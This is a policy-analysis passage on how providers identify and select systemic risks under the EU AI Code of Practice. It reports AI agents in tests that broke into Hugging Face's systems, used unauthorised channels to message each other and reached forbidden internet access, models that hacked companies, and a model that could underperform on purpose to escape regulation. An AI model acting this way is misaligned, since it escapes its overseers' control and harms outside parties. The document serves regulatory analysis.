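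For cyber offence, the Code emphasises models that make attacks easier for malicious people. An attack can also happen without anyone intending it, as in the July events, so a provider can't rely only on measures such as vetting its users.

The incident also supports several entries outside the compulsory list, including the contamination of shared AI resources. Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, so altered files could have spread to their products. Hugging Face found no tampering, so for this risk the intrusion was closer to a near miss. Another entry is privacy, because the agents obtained some private data, though apparently not much.

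The least obvious candidate is that safeguards meant to prevent attacks could also delay recovery from them. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. The team had to switch to an open model running on its own computers. A hospital or power company without that option could take longer to recover. A search of the literature on dangerous capabilities might well miss this risk.

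The events behind these entries show that such an intrusion can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The agents were working on a test that invited them to find security flaws, without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

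There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Two disclosures so close together might mean that the danger had grown, or that companies had begun to look for it. Either way, a provider with a similar model now has good reason to list the risk.

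OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the July intrusion but may not cover future incidents. (Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel.) One difficulty is that the model mainly responsible was never on the market. The Code requires incident reporting throughout a model's life, including development, but requires post-market monitoring only from release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

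The law also isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. If providers don't report incidents when they are unsure, the official record will have some of the same gaps as the public databases.

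OpenAI could have identified the risk earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which the security team treated as a security incident. The security team closed some of the weaknesses, and the tests resumed. The leaders who oversaw that response didn't know how significant the communication between agents was.

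The observations in May arguably met the Code's definition of a near miss. If OpenAI had treated them as one, it could have listed cooperation between supposedly isolated agents as a candidate risk about six weeks before the intrusion. It would also have had a reason to monitor the agents' reasoning during the tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

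## The 2025 process: classifying candidates by nature and source

Once a provider has compiled its candidate risks, Measure 2.1 requires it to analyse their relevant characteristics, such as their nature and sources, before deciding which are systemic. A risk's nature is how it behaves, and its sources are the factors that could give rise to it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". This applies even to providers that have not signed the Code, though they may classify the sources differently.

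### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, lists three "essential" and six "contributing" characteristics of systemic risks. They replaced the first draft's eight dimensions. The essential ones restate the Act's definition, and automated cyberattacks are a candidate that plausibly has all three:

1. **The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.** The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned that frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. It found them better than earlier models on cost, speed and accuracy.
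2. **It has a significant impact on the EU market.** An attack that stopped card payments in several countries would qualify.
3. **The impact can spread at scale across the value chain.** If many companies build coding tools on one model, attackers may be able to misuse the same ability through any of them.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier | A model becomes able to plan and run a whole cyberattack, where its predecessor could only write parts of the code |
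| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | A chatbot's political slant matters more with 50 million users than with 5,000 |
| High velocity | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can mitigate it | Malicious software spreads overnight, before the maker of the vulnerable program can fix it |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction | A power cut stops water pumps, and hospitals then have to close |
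| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort, or is impossible | A model reveals medical records, and nobody can make them private again |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One person releases a dangerous pathogen |

The Code sets no minimum number of contributing characteristics and no order of importance among them, so providers can reach different results. Automated cyberattacks have at least five of the six characteristics. Emotional dependence on chatbots is clearly reach-dependent and may be hard to reverse, but it develops slowly and no small group sets it off. Requiring four characteristics would exclude this risk, but requiring only one would not.

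A fixed minimum would be hard to defend in any case, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence, and the Act's definition of systemic risk contains only the essential characteristics. A risk that has all three is therefore systemic even if it is slow and reversible. The contributing characteristics are more useful as evidence in doubtful cases. For instance, wide reach helps show a significant impact on the market, and a tendency to cascade helps show that harm can spread at scale.

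One of the Code's recitals supports this approach. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definition and the probability and severity of harm. The characteristics of high velocity and asymmetric impact describe attacks and accidents better than gradual harms, so a provider that simply counted characteristics would tend to prioritise sudden disasters over slow harms, even when the slow harms were more likely and equally severe.

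### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources of systemic risk in three groups.

| Group | Entries in the Code |
|---|---|
| 14 capabilities: what the model is able to do | Offensive hacking; helping with CBRN or similar weapons; causing serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself, or changing the environment it runs in; automating AI research; handling several media, such as text and video; using tools and computers; controlling physical systems |
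| 10 propensities: what it tends to do | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using its capabilities harmfully; inventing facts or obscuring sources; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; power-seeking or harmful resistance to having its goals changed; colluding with other AI; failing to coordinate, or coming into conflict, with other AI |
| 13 affordances and other sources: its configuration, properties and setting | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; the way the provider releases it; the level of human oversight; guardrails that attackers can remove; vulnerability to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; the number of business users and end-users; the balance between attackers and defenders; the vulnerability of the environment it affects; lack of explainability or transparency; interactions with other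 AI; inappropriate use |

"Lawlessness" here means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. The list is open-ended, and some entries overlap. It is also a minimum, because the glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variants as introducing the least that a term covers. A provider should therefore consider all 37 entries and add others that fit its model.

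*Regulating AI Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment that shows why the groups need separate attention. Claude, Anthropic's model, ran a small office vending machine. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock to employees' tastes, so it had much of the capability the job needed. But it also had a propensity to sell metal cubes below cost and give employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, with improved models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its users and surroundings had changed between the two offices, though its capabilities presumably hadn't.

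Each group needs a different kind of test. A capability test should find the most that a model can do, so the Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the risk scenario. One clear success can establish a capability, but a propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many trials in realistic conditions. The measured rate may still be too low if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. To study affordances, evaluators can run the same model with different tools or permissions and compare the outcomes.

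The source also affects which safeguards will work. Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts to delete a protected database, makes an attempt in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and has the access it would need in 5 million sessions a year. The expected number of deletions is:

0.40 × 0.0001 × 5,000,000 = 200 a year

The first figure reflects a capability, the second a propensity and the third an affordance. Further training that halved the rate of attempts would prevent 100 deletions. Withdrawing access from 4 million of the sessions would instead prevent 160, without changing the model. The calculation assumes the three figures are independent, which may be wrong if, for example, a more capable agent also makes more attempts.

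Sources also matter when a provider sets limits on acceptable risk. The Code requires providers to define risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities and other measures. Capability tiers suit cyber offence, where a tier could be the ability to break into a well-defended network. They suit emotional dependence less well, because much of that risk comes from the number of users and how vulnerable they are. For risks outside the compulsory four, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

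Most serious risks have several sources. The Code's description of loss of control mentions capabilities such as self-replication, deception and reasoning about oneself, and propensities such as misalignment, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. It names no affordances, though they can be decisive. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were running without some of their usual safeguards and found exposed credentials to use. A provider that considered only the sources in the Code's description would have missed both factors.

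### Two readings of "specific to"

The requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities is the hardest of the three essential characteristics to apply. A narrow reading includes only risks that appear at the frontier of AI capability, while a broad reading also includes existing risks that greater capability or wider reach makes worse.

| Candidate risk | Compared with older models | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
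|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that carry out a complex cyberattack unaided | Older models cannot do it | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Prejudice against speakers of a dialect | Older models show some, and the new model shows more | Does not qualify | Qualifies, because capability makes it worse |
| Gender stereotypes in stories that a chatbot writes | The new model is no worse but has millions more users | Does not qualify | Qualifies only if reach is enough |

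The chairs who drafted the Code favoured the narrow reading, and the ordinary meaning of "specific" supports it. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act supports it only in part. The recital states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence adds that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach".

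Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) rely on that second half in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, but the views are their own. They also cite Annex XIII of the Act, which lists criteria for designating models. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

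If the Commission can designate a model because of its reach, it would be strange if reach could never make a risk systemic. Otherwise, the provider of a widely used but unremarkable model would have to search for risks specific to capabilities its model doesn't have. But this argument relies on recital 111 and Annex XIII, which are about classifying models, whereas Article 3(65) defines the risks. The Code also lists reach-dependence only as a contributing characteristic.

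In its strictest form, the narrow reading takes "specific" to mean that only frontier models could pose the risk. Much of the compulsory list would then fail the Code's own test, because people could build weapons and attack computer networks long before AI could help them. The Code describes both CBRN risks and cyber offence as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, which are ways AI makes existing dangers worse.

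The most sensible reading is probably between the two. A risk would qualify if frontier capabilities made it materially worse than it already is with older models and other available tools. A bias could then be systemic if it grows with capability, but not if it is equally strong in every model, however many people encounter it. This reading would leave some serious harms to other laws, in which civil society groups found gaps, but it gives every part of the definition an effect.

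Legal scholars have not settled the matter. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, thinks many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary sets out the strongest arguments on each side, and its contributors say so when they favor one.

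Article 3(65) can be read in two ways, according to a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis that Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises. Karathanasis blames unclear, repetitive terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", which leave doubt about where a risk must originate and how far it must affect the market. Karathanasis worries that companies will take advantage of this uncertainty. A provider could concede that a risk is significant but argue that it isn't "systemic", or that it fits none of the Code's categories.

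Karathanasis assessed a draft of the Code's taxonomy against five factors: effects on the market, effects on society, effects on both at once, the potential to spread, and dependence on context. Dependence on context has no direct equivalent among the Code's nine characteristics. The Code treats context mainly as a source of risk, for example in its entry on the vulnerability of the environment a model affects.

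Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is "recursive" and backward-looking because it compares models with the most advanced ones that already exist, and that it does not identify any particular danger. Carey also points out that Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or make clear whether the Commission must use all of them. The Code's contributing characteristics have the same gap.

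On the narrow reading, a moving standard could exclude a risk just as it becomes more common. For example, imitating someone's relatives convincingly enough to defraud that person might at first require one of the best models, but two years later free models might do it too. The risk would then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities. This can't remove any of the four compulsory risks, but it could remove a risk that a provider had identified for itself.

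Carey expects developers to favour risks they can measure technically, because they have most of the expertise and the Act leaves much of the definition to them. As evidence, Carey cites the third draft's move of fundamental rights to a secondary list. The final Code partly answers this criticism by requiring providers to consider those rights when they search for candidates. But providers may still find it easier to show that hacking ability rises with capability than to show that damage to democratic debate does.

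According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release, but a provider must first classify its candidates before then. If the provider is unsure whether a risk depends on frontier capabilities, the Code's precautionary recital is a good reason to keep the candidate for now.

### Measuring high-impact capabilities

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a second JRC study, offers a way to measure whether a model is among the most advanced by combining its scores on several public benchmarks into one number. The study's example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question; GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take an expert more than 30 minutes; the hardest level of the MATH reasoning test; and HumanEval,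 a test of simple programming.

Their technique is principal components analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so the four scores contain a lot of shared information. The analysis looks for a weighted combination of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It has three steps:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary, so that no test dominates because of its scale.
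2. Find the combination of the adjusted scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, which the study interprets as general capability.
3. Use the weights from that combination to calculate a score for any model.

A model's combined score is the weighted sum of its benchmark scores, entered as fractions between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

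| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. After adjusting for scale, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, so a plain average would probably rank the models in much the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simplified version like this for a regulator that wants a method that is easier to explain.

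The method makes Carey's recursive definition usable, but the regulator still has to choose a threshold for how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced. That choice matters more than the arithmetic. The study used GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold, which put nine of the 33 models in the high-impact group. With o1-preview as the reference model, only two would have qualified. Mistral Large would have passed the GPT-4o threshold with about 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

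The ranking was fairly stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues removed each benchmark in turn and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. This is reassuring about the overall order, but less so for models near the threshold, where a small change can reverse the result.

The score's reliability depends on the benchmarks used. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering, and the study describes its data as a proof of concept with known failures. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be too easy to separate frontier models by May 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and dropping any benchmark on which the top three models are within one percentage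 point of the maximum.

A provider would save money by starting with MMLU-Pro and stopping if its model scored below 65%, an illustrative threshold. GPQA-diamond and MATH would come next, and only models that did well enough would go on to the remaining benchmarks, including expensive tests of AI agents. A provider might make its model underperform to escape regulation. According to the study, damage to the company's reputation should discourage this. The study also suggests that the regulator's own result should prevail if the regulator gets a much better score with the same method.

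A more basic limitation for classifying risks is that the method measures whether a model is highly capable in general, not whether a particular risk depends on that capability. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should strongly predict systemic risk as well as capability. The study doesn't test whether its score predicts any kind of harm.

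A provider could extend the method by measuring a candidate risk, such as success at hacking tasks or the rate of prejudiced answers, in a range of models and plotting the results against the models' general capability scores. A sharp rise near the frontier would satisfy even the narrow reading. A steady increase would support the broad one, and a flat line would suggest that the risk depends little on capability.

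### Measuring reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are concerned mainly with biases that do little harm in a single conversation but add up over millions. If a popular chatbot always argued against regulating AI, for example, some of its users might change their minds, and eventually public opinion could shift. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they consider it almost certain that harms of this kind are happening now, because people already use these models so widely.

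They stress that a model does not have to be highly capable to cause such harms. That is a good argument for regulating widely used models, but it also makes the harms harder to describe as "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

Under their proposal, each company that gives people access to a model would report three monthly figures to the regulator:

- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through a website or app
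- for services without registration, the number of internet addresses that did the same
- users who passed that number through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

The regulator would add up the figures for each model. The API count alone would be far too low, because one API user may be a business with many customers. If a tutoring app with 2 million users connects to a model through one account, the company that runs the API would report one user and the app's operator would report 2 million. Some people would be counted more than once, but according to the study, this double counting should be negligible.

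Röttger and colleagues reject easier measures such as downloads and social media mentions, which reflect popularity but cannot show how many people in the EU use a model each month. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which model, let alone which version, is behind the product they use. They leave the exact thresholds open because nobody has the necessary data yet. They suggest that a company might have to report once it has thousands of users, and that reach might become relevant to systemic risk once a model has millions. They do not address whether the Act allows the regulator to demand these reports.

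A provider can use the same figures to judge whether a candidate risk is reach-dependent, but the figures leave out many of the people a model affects. The study excludes anyone who only reads AI-generated text or receives an automated decision, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. It also excludes models that have few users but operate in critical places, such as hospitals and power networks. For discrimination in hiring, the measure would count the recruiters who use a model but not the applicants it assesses, so the provider would need to estimate the number of applicants separately.

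## The 2025 process: selecting which risks to pursue

After classifying its candidate risks, a provider decides which of them are systemic risks of its model. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the final list for every model includes four specified risks, the core that remained after disputes over the drafts. The provider then adds any other candidate that it identifies as systemic "based on" its analysis of the candidate's characteristics.

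### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, defines them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. They include making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, acquire, release or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the harm those people could do.
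- Loss of control: the danger that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. This could happen if a model's goals differ from what people intend, or if it deceives people, seeks power, resists having its goals changed, copies or improves itself, or creates other AI autonomously.
- Cyber offence: risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might do this by automatically finding vulnerabilities or writing the code to exploit them.
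- Harmful manipulation: risks from enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

A provider can't drop one of these risks by showing that its model is bad at the relevant tasks. Even if the model fails every biology test, the provider still needs to develop CBRN scenarios and do some evaluation. The work can be light, though, because the Code's recitals make scrutiny proportionate to the risk and allow a less advanced method if it conclusively rules the risk out.

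The definitions contain no numbers, so providers have to judge what they cover. Helping someone deceive a single central bank governor could count as harmful manipulation, because the governor makes high-stakes decisions. A shopping assistant that talks millions of lonely customers into overspending is harder to classify. Some assessors would call this the strategic distortion of behaviour in a large population, and would have to include it. Others would see an ordinary consumer-protection problem and handle it under the optional route.

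The Code sets no threshold for that route, neither a minimum probability nor a number of risks that a provider should find. A provider could complete the whole process and identify no risks beyond the four.

### What follows from selection

Only the risks on the final list need scenarios, evaluations and estimates of harm. Under the Code's guideline, an evaluation team needs at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse its tests for most risks and methods, so each additional risk can add weeks of work.

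The two routes differ mainly when the provider sets limits on acceptable risk. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For harmful manipulation, a tier might be the ability to change people's voting intentions more effectively than professional campaigners can.

Tiers are the default for a provider-identified risk, but the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For discrimination in hiring, for example, it could set a maximum difference between the rates at which a tool rejects equally qualified men and women. This option is sensible, but it gives the AI Office less warning of future problems. When a risk has tiers, the provider must describe the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Neither duty applies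 when it uses other criteria.

Before going ahead with a model, the provider must judge that each identified risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. In both judgements, it will probably not consider candidate risks that it has already rejected.

Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office on request how they followed the Code. This should include their reasons for rejecting a serious candidate. Otherwise the AI Office could not tell from the final list whether the provider had considered a missing risk or overlooked it.

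### Three possible selection rules

The words "based on" allow at least three selection rules. Under one, a provider could accept a candidate risk only if it has all three essential characteristics: being specific to high-impact capabilities, having a significant impact on the EU market, and being able to spread at scale across the value chain. This rule is closest to the Act's definition, and an outsider can check the provider's reasons for its judgment on each characteristic.

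It works less well when the answers are uncertain. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a candidate has each characteristic, and the three judgements are independent. The chance that it has all three is:

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51

With 70% confidence in each part of the definition, the chance that a candidate meets every part falls to 34%. A candidate can look likely to pass each part and still be more likely than not to fail the definition. The provider has to decide how much confidence to require.

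Adding up scores avoids rejecting a risk over one doubtful characteristic. A provider might give each of the Code's nine characteristics up to 3 points and select every risk that scores more than 15. But a risk with full points on the six contributing characteristics would score 18 and be selected even if it had none of the essential ones. Some characteristics also overlap, so the total can count the same fact twice. For example, harm that cascades often spreads quickly.

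Expert judgement can account for things that no scoring sheet includes, such as a new kind of misuse. It is also the hardest selection rule to check. The experts often work for the provider, which saves money if they select fewer risks, and two panels may select different risks given the same evidence.

Providers should use the essential characteristics to decide whether a risk qualifies, because no scoring system can override the Act. Applying them takes judgement, so providers should write down their reasons and keep a candidate risk when it is unclear whether it qualifies. Scores are better for deciding which risks to study first than which to leave out.

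### How risk matrices can misrank risks

Many organisations score risks with a matrix, a grid with probability levels on one axis and severity levels on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The Code accepts matrices for estimating risks that a provider has already selected, and a provider could easily use one for selection too.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix might have two levels of probability and two of severity, with each scale running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. It would rate a risk high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise.

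| Risk | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Risk B gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is more than twice that of A or C. Whenever probability and severity add up to 0.75, as they do in this example, every risk with a medium rating has a smaller expected loss than every risk with a low rating. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would give better results.

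AI risks often follow a similar pattern, in which the more severe harms are less likely. Chatbots often give wrong answers, usually with trivial consequences, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare but catastrophic. A matrix like this one would tend to underrate risks that are moderately likely and moderately severe.

Cox also found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that a single cell can contain very different risks. If "unlikely" means below 1% and "high impact" means a loss of more than €1 billion, a 0.5% chance of losing €2 billion gets the same rating as a 0.5% chance of losing €2 trillion, even though the expected losses are €10 million and €10 billion.

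More levels and better boundaries reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. A provider with even rough figures should use them directly. If it has none, a matrix won't make its guesses more reliable.

### A simple inclusion test

With rough figures, a provider can ask whether assessing a risk is worth the cost. It would pursue the risk if:

probability × loss × expected reduction > cost of assessment

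The expected reduction is the share of the expected loss that the provider would prevent by assessing the risk and acting on what it found. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real risk.

| Probability | Loss | Expected reduction | Expected benefit | Cost of assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10 billion | 10% | €10 million | €2 million | Pursue |
| 0.1% | €10 billion | 10% | €1 million | €2 million | Do not pursue |

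The break-even probability is 0.2%. Very few estimates of AI risks are precise enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%, so the test is most useful when the estimated probability is far from 0.2%.

A provider also can't use the test to exclude a risk that meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the definition doesn't mention the cost of assessment. But the provider can use the test to justify keeping a doubtful candidate or to decide how much work a risk deserves.

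The calculation assumes that the provider counts everybody's losses. In practice, the provider pays the €2 million, while other people would bear most of the €10 billion. If the provider stood to lose only €100 million and counted only that loss, it would put the expected benefit at €100,000, even with a 1% probability, and drop the risk.

Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as a corrupted election or the loss of privacy. An expected loss does not show who suffers or whether anyone can repair the damage.

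Results also depend on how the provider divides its list of risks. A risk with a 1% probability passes the test, but if the provider splits it into ten scenarios of 0.1% each and budgets €2 million for each one, all ten fail. The provider should test related scenarios together.

The test can also reject a risk that is worth a brief check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability, and a 1% chance of causing the €10 billion loss if it does. The overall probability is 0.1%, so a full assessment fails the test. But if a reliable €100,000 trial could show whether the model has the ability, the provider would need the full assessment only one time in ten. The expected cost would fall to €300,000, well below the expected benefit of €1 million.

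### Three candidates, step by step

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

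Earlier findings were less worrying. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A provider that had assessed the risk in July would have had good reason to reassess it in December.

The table shows how the process applies to this risk, to discrimination that one model spreads through many hiring tools, and to the concentration of power. The figures in the inclusion test are again illustrative, and each assessment costs €2 million.

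| Step | Attacks on deployed cryptography | Discrimination through hiring tools | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Public security; society as a whole | Fundamental rights | Society as a whole |
| Reason for listing it | Two companies' findings with unreleased models | Research on bias in models of different sizes | Expert opinion; one of the Code's own examples |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Probably | Disputed | Plausible, if AI can replace much skilled work |
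| Significant impact on the EU market? | Yes, if attackers can exploit the weaknesses | Yes, if many employers use the tools | Yes |
| Can spread across the value chain? | Yes, if a released model has the ability | Yes | Disputed |
| Contributing characteristics | Capability-dependent, fast, cascading, hard to reverse, asymmetric | Reach-dependent, hard to reverse, perhaps capability-dependent | Capability-dependent, reach-dependent, cascading, hard to reverse, asymmetric |
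| Main sources | Hacking ability; theft or leaks; vulnerable older systems | Discriminatory bias; number of business users; lack of transparency | Automated AI research; scalability; number of users |
| Inclusion test | 1% × €50 billion × 5% = €25 million: pass | 20% × €500 million × 10% = €10 million: pass | 5% × €1 trillion × 0.001% = €500,000: fail |
| Reasonable decision | Include under cyber offence | Include, then test whether bias grows with capability | Include, with a limited assessment |

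The outcome for these candidates would depend on the selection rule. A provider that required clear proof of every essential characteristic might keep only the cryptography risk. One that gave a point for each contributing characteristic would score cryptography and concentration of power at 5. Discrimination would come last, at 2 or 3, even though it has the clearest route through the value chain.

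#### Attacks on cryptography

Most assessors would put this risk on the list, but they might disagree about where. The definition of cyber offence mentions automated vulnerability discovery, which suggests that the risk is already compulsory. A separate entry could be justified because the harm need not involve a new break-in. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Listing the risk under cyber offence seems better because the provider then has to define capability tiers for it.

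Assessors could also disagree about its urgency. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. The two descriptions are compatible, but an assessor who relied on the second might choose a probability of 0.1%. The expected benefit would then be €2.5 million, just enough to pass.

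There is a strong case that the harm is hard to reverse. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that some hardware and firmware protections in existing equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Stolen records also can't be made secret again once someone has decrypted them.

It is harder to tell whether the risk can spread across the value chain, because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased and products built on the companies' public models may not have the same ability. If a provider can show that a released model lacks this ability, that model poses much less risk. But to show that, the provider would need to test for it, which is a reason to select the risk.

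#### Discrimination in hiring

Using one model in many hiring tools can make discrimination worse even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is:

0.20⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

If all five use tools built on one model and that model always makes the same mistake about that person, the chance is 20%. Real tools would fall between these extremes, because employers give them different instructions and data.

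The main dispute is over whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that under current law a risk meets this test only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced models do. They describe the evidence on bias as mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families.

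They still conclude that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk, partly because advanced models have wider uses and people trust them more. This part of the argument is weaker, because wide use is a matter of reach and a recruitment company may well choose a cheap older model over the most advanced one. The provider could get better evidence by giving its new and old models the same sets of matched CVs and comparing how the models treat each group.

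Assessors might also value the harm differently. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring has economic effects because it prevents the best match between workers and jobs. An assessor who counted only those effects might reduce the illustrative loss from €500 million to €50 million. The expected benefit would then fall to €1 million, and the risk would fail the inclusion test. An assessor who gave weight to dignity and equal treatment would not accept the €50 million figure.

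#### Concentration of power

A provider has an unusual conflict of interest here, because it may be one of the companies gaining power. Its own staff would decide whether its success is a systemic risk, which is a good reason to ask outsiders.

Assessors could reasonably disagree about how much the value chain contributes to this risk. Some might argue that the risk comes from who owns and controls the most capable models, and that the products built on them contribute little. Others might argue that dependence spreads through those products, because each business that builds on a model gives its provider more influence. The second view is plausible for a model that hospitals, banks and government departments all rely on, but much less so for one with few customers.

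The inclusion test is of little help because its result depends mostly on how much one company's assessment would reduce the risk, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. If the reduction is 0.001%, the expected benefit is €500,000 and the risk fails the test, but if it is 0.01%, the benefit is €5 million and the risk passes.

Capability tiers would also be awkward, because the danger depends on institutions as well as on what the model can do. A provider could instead use criteria such as the share of an essential service that would stop working if it withdrew the model. A limited assessment could start by measuring that share.

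### What platforms found under the Digital Services Act

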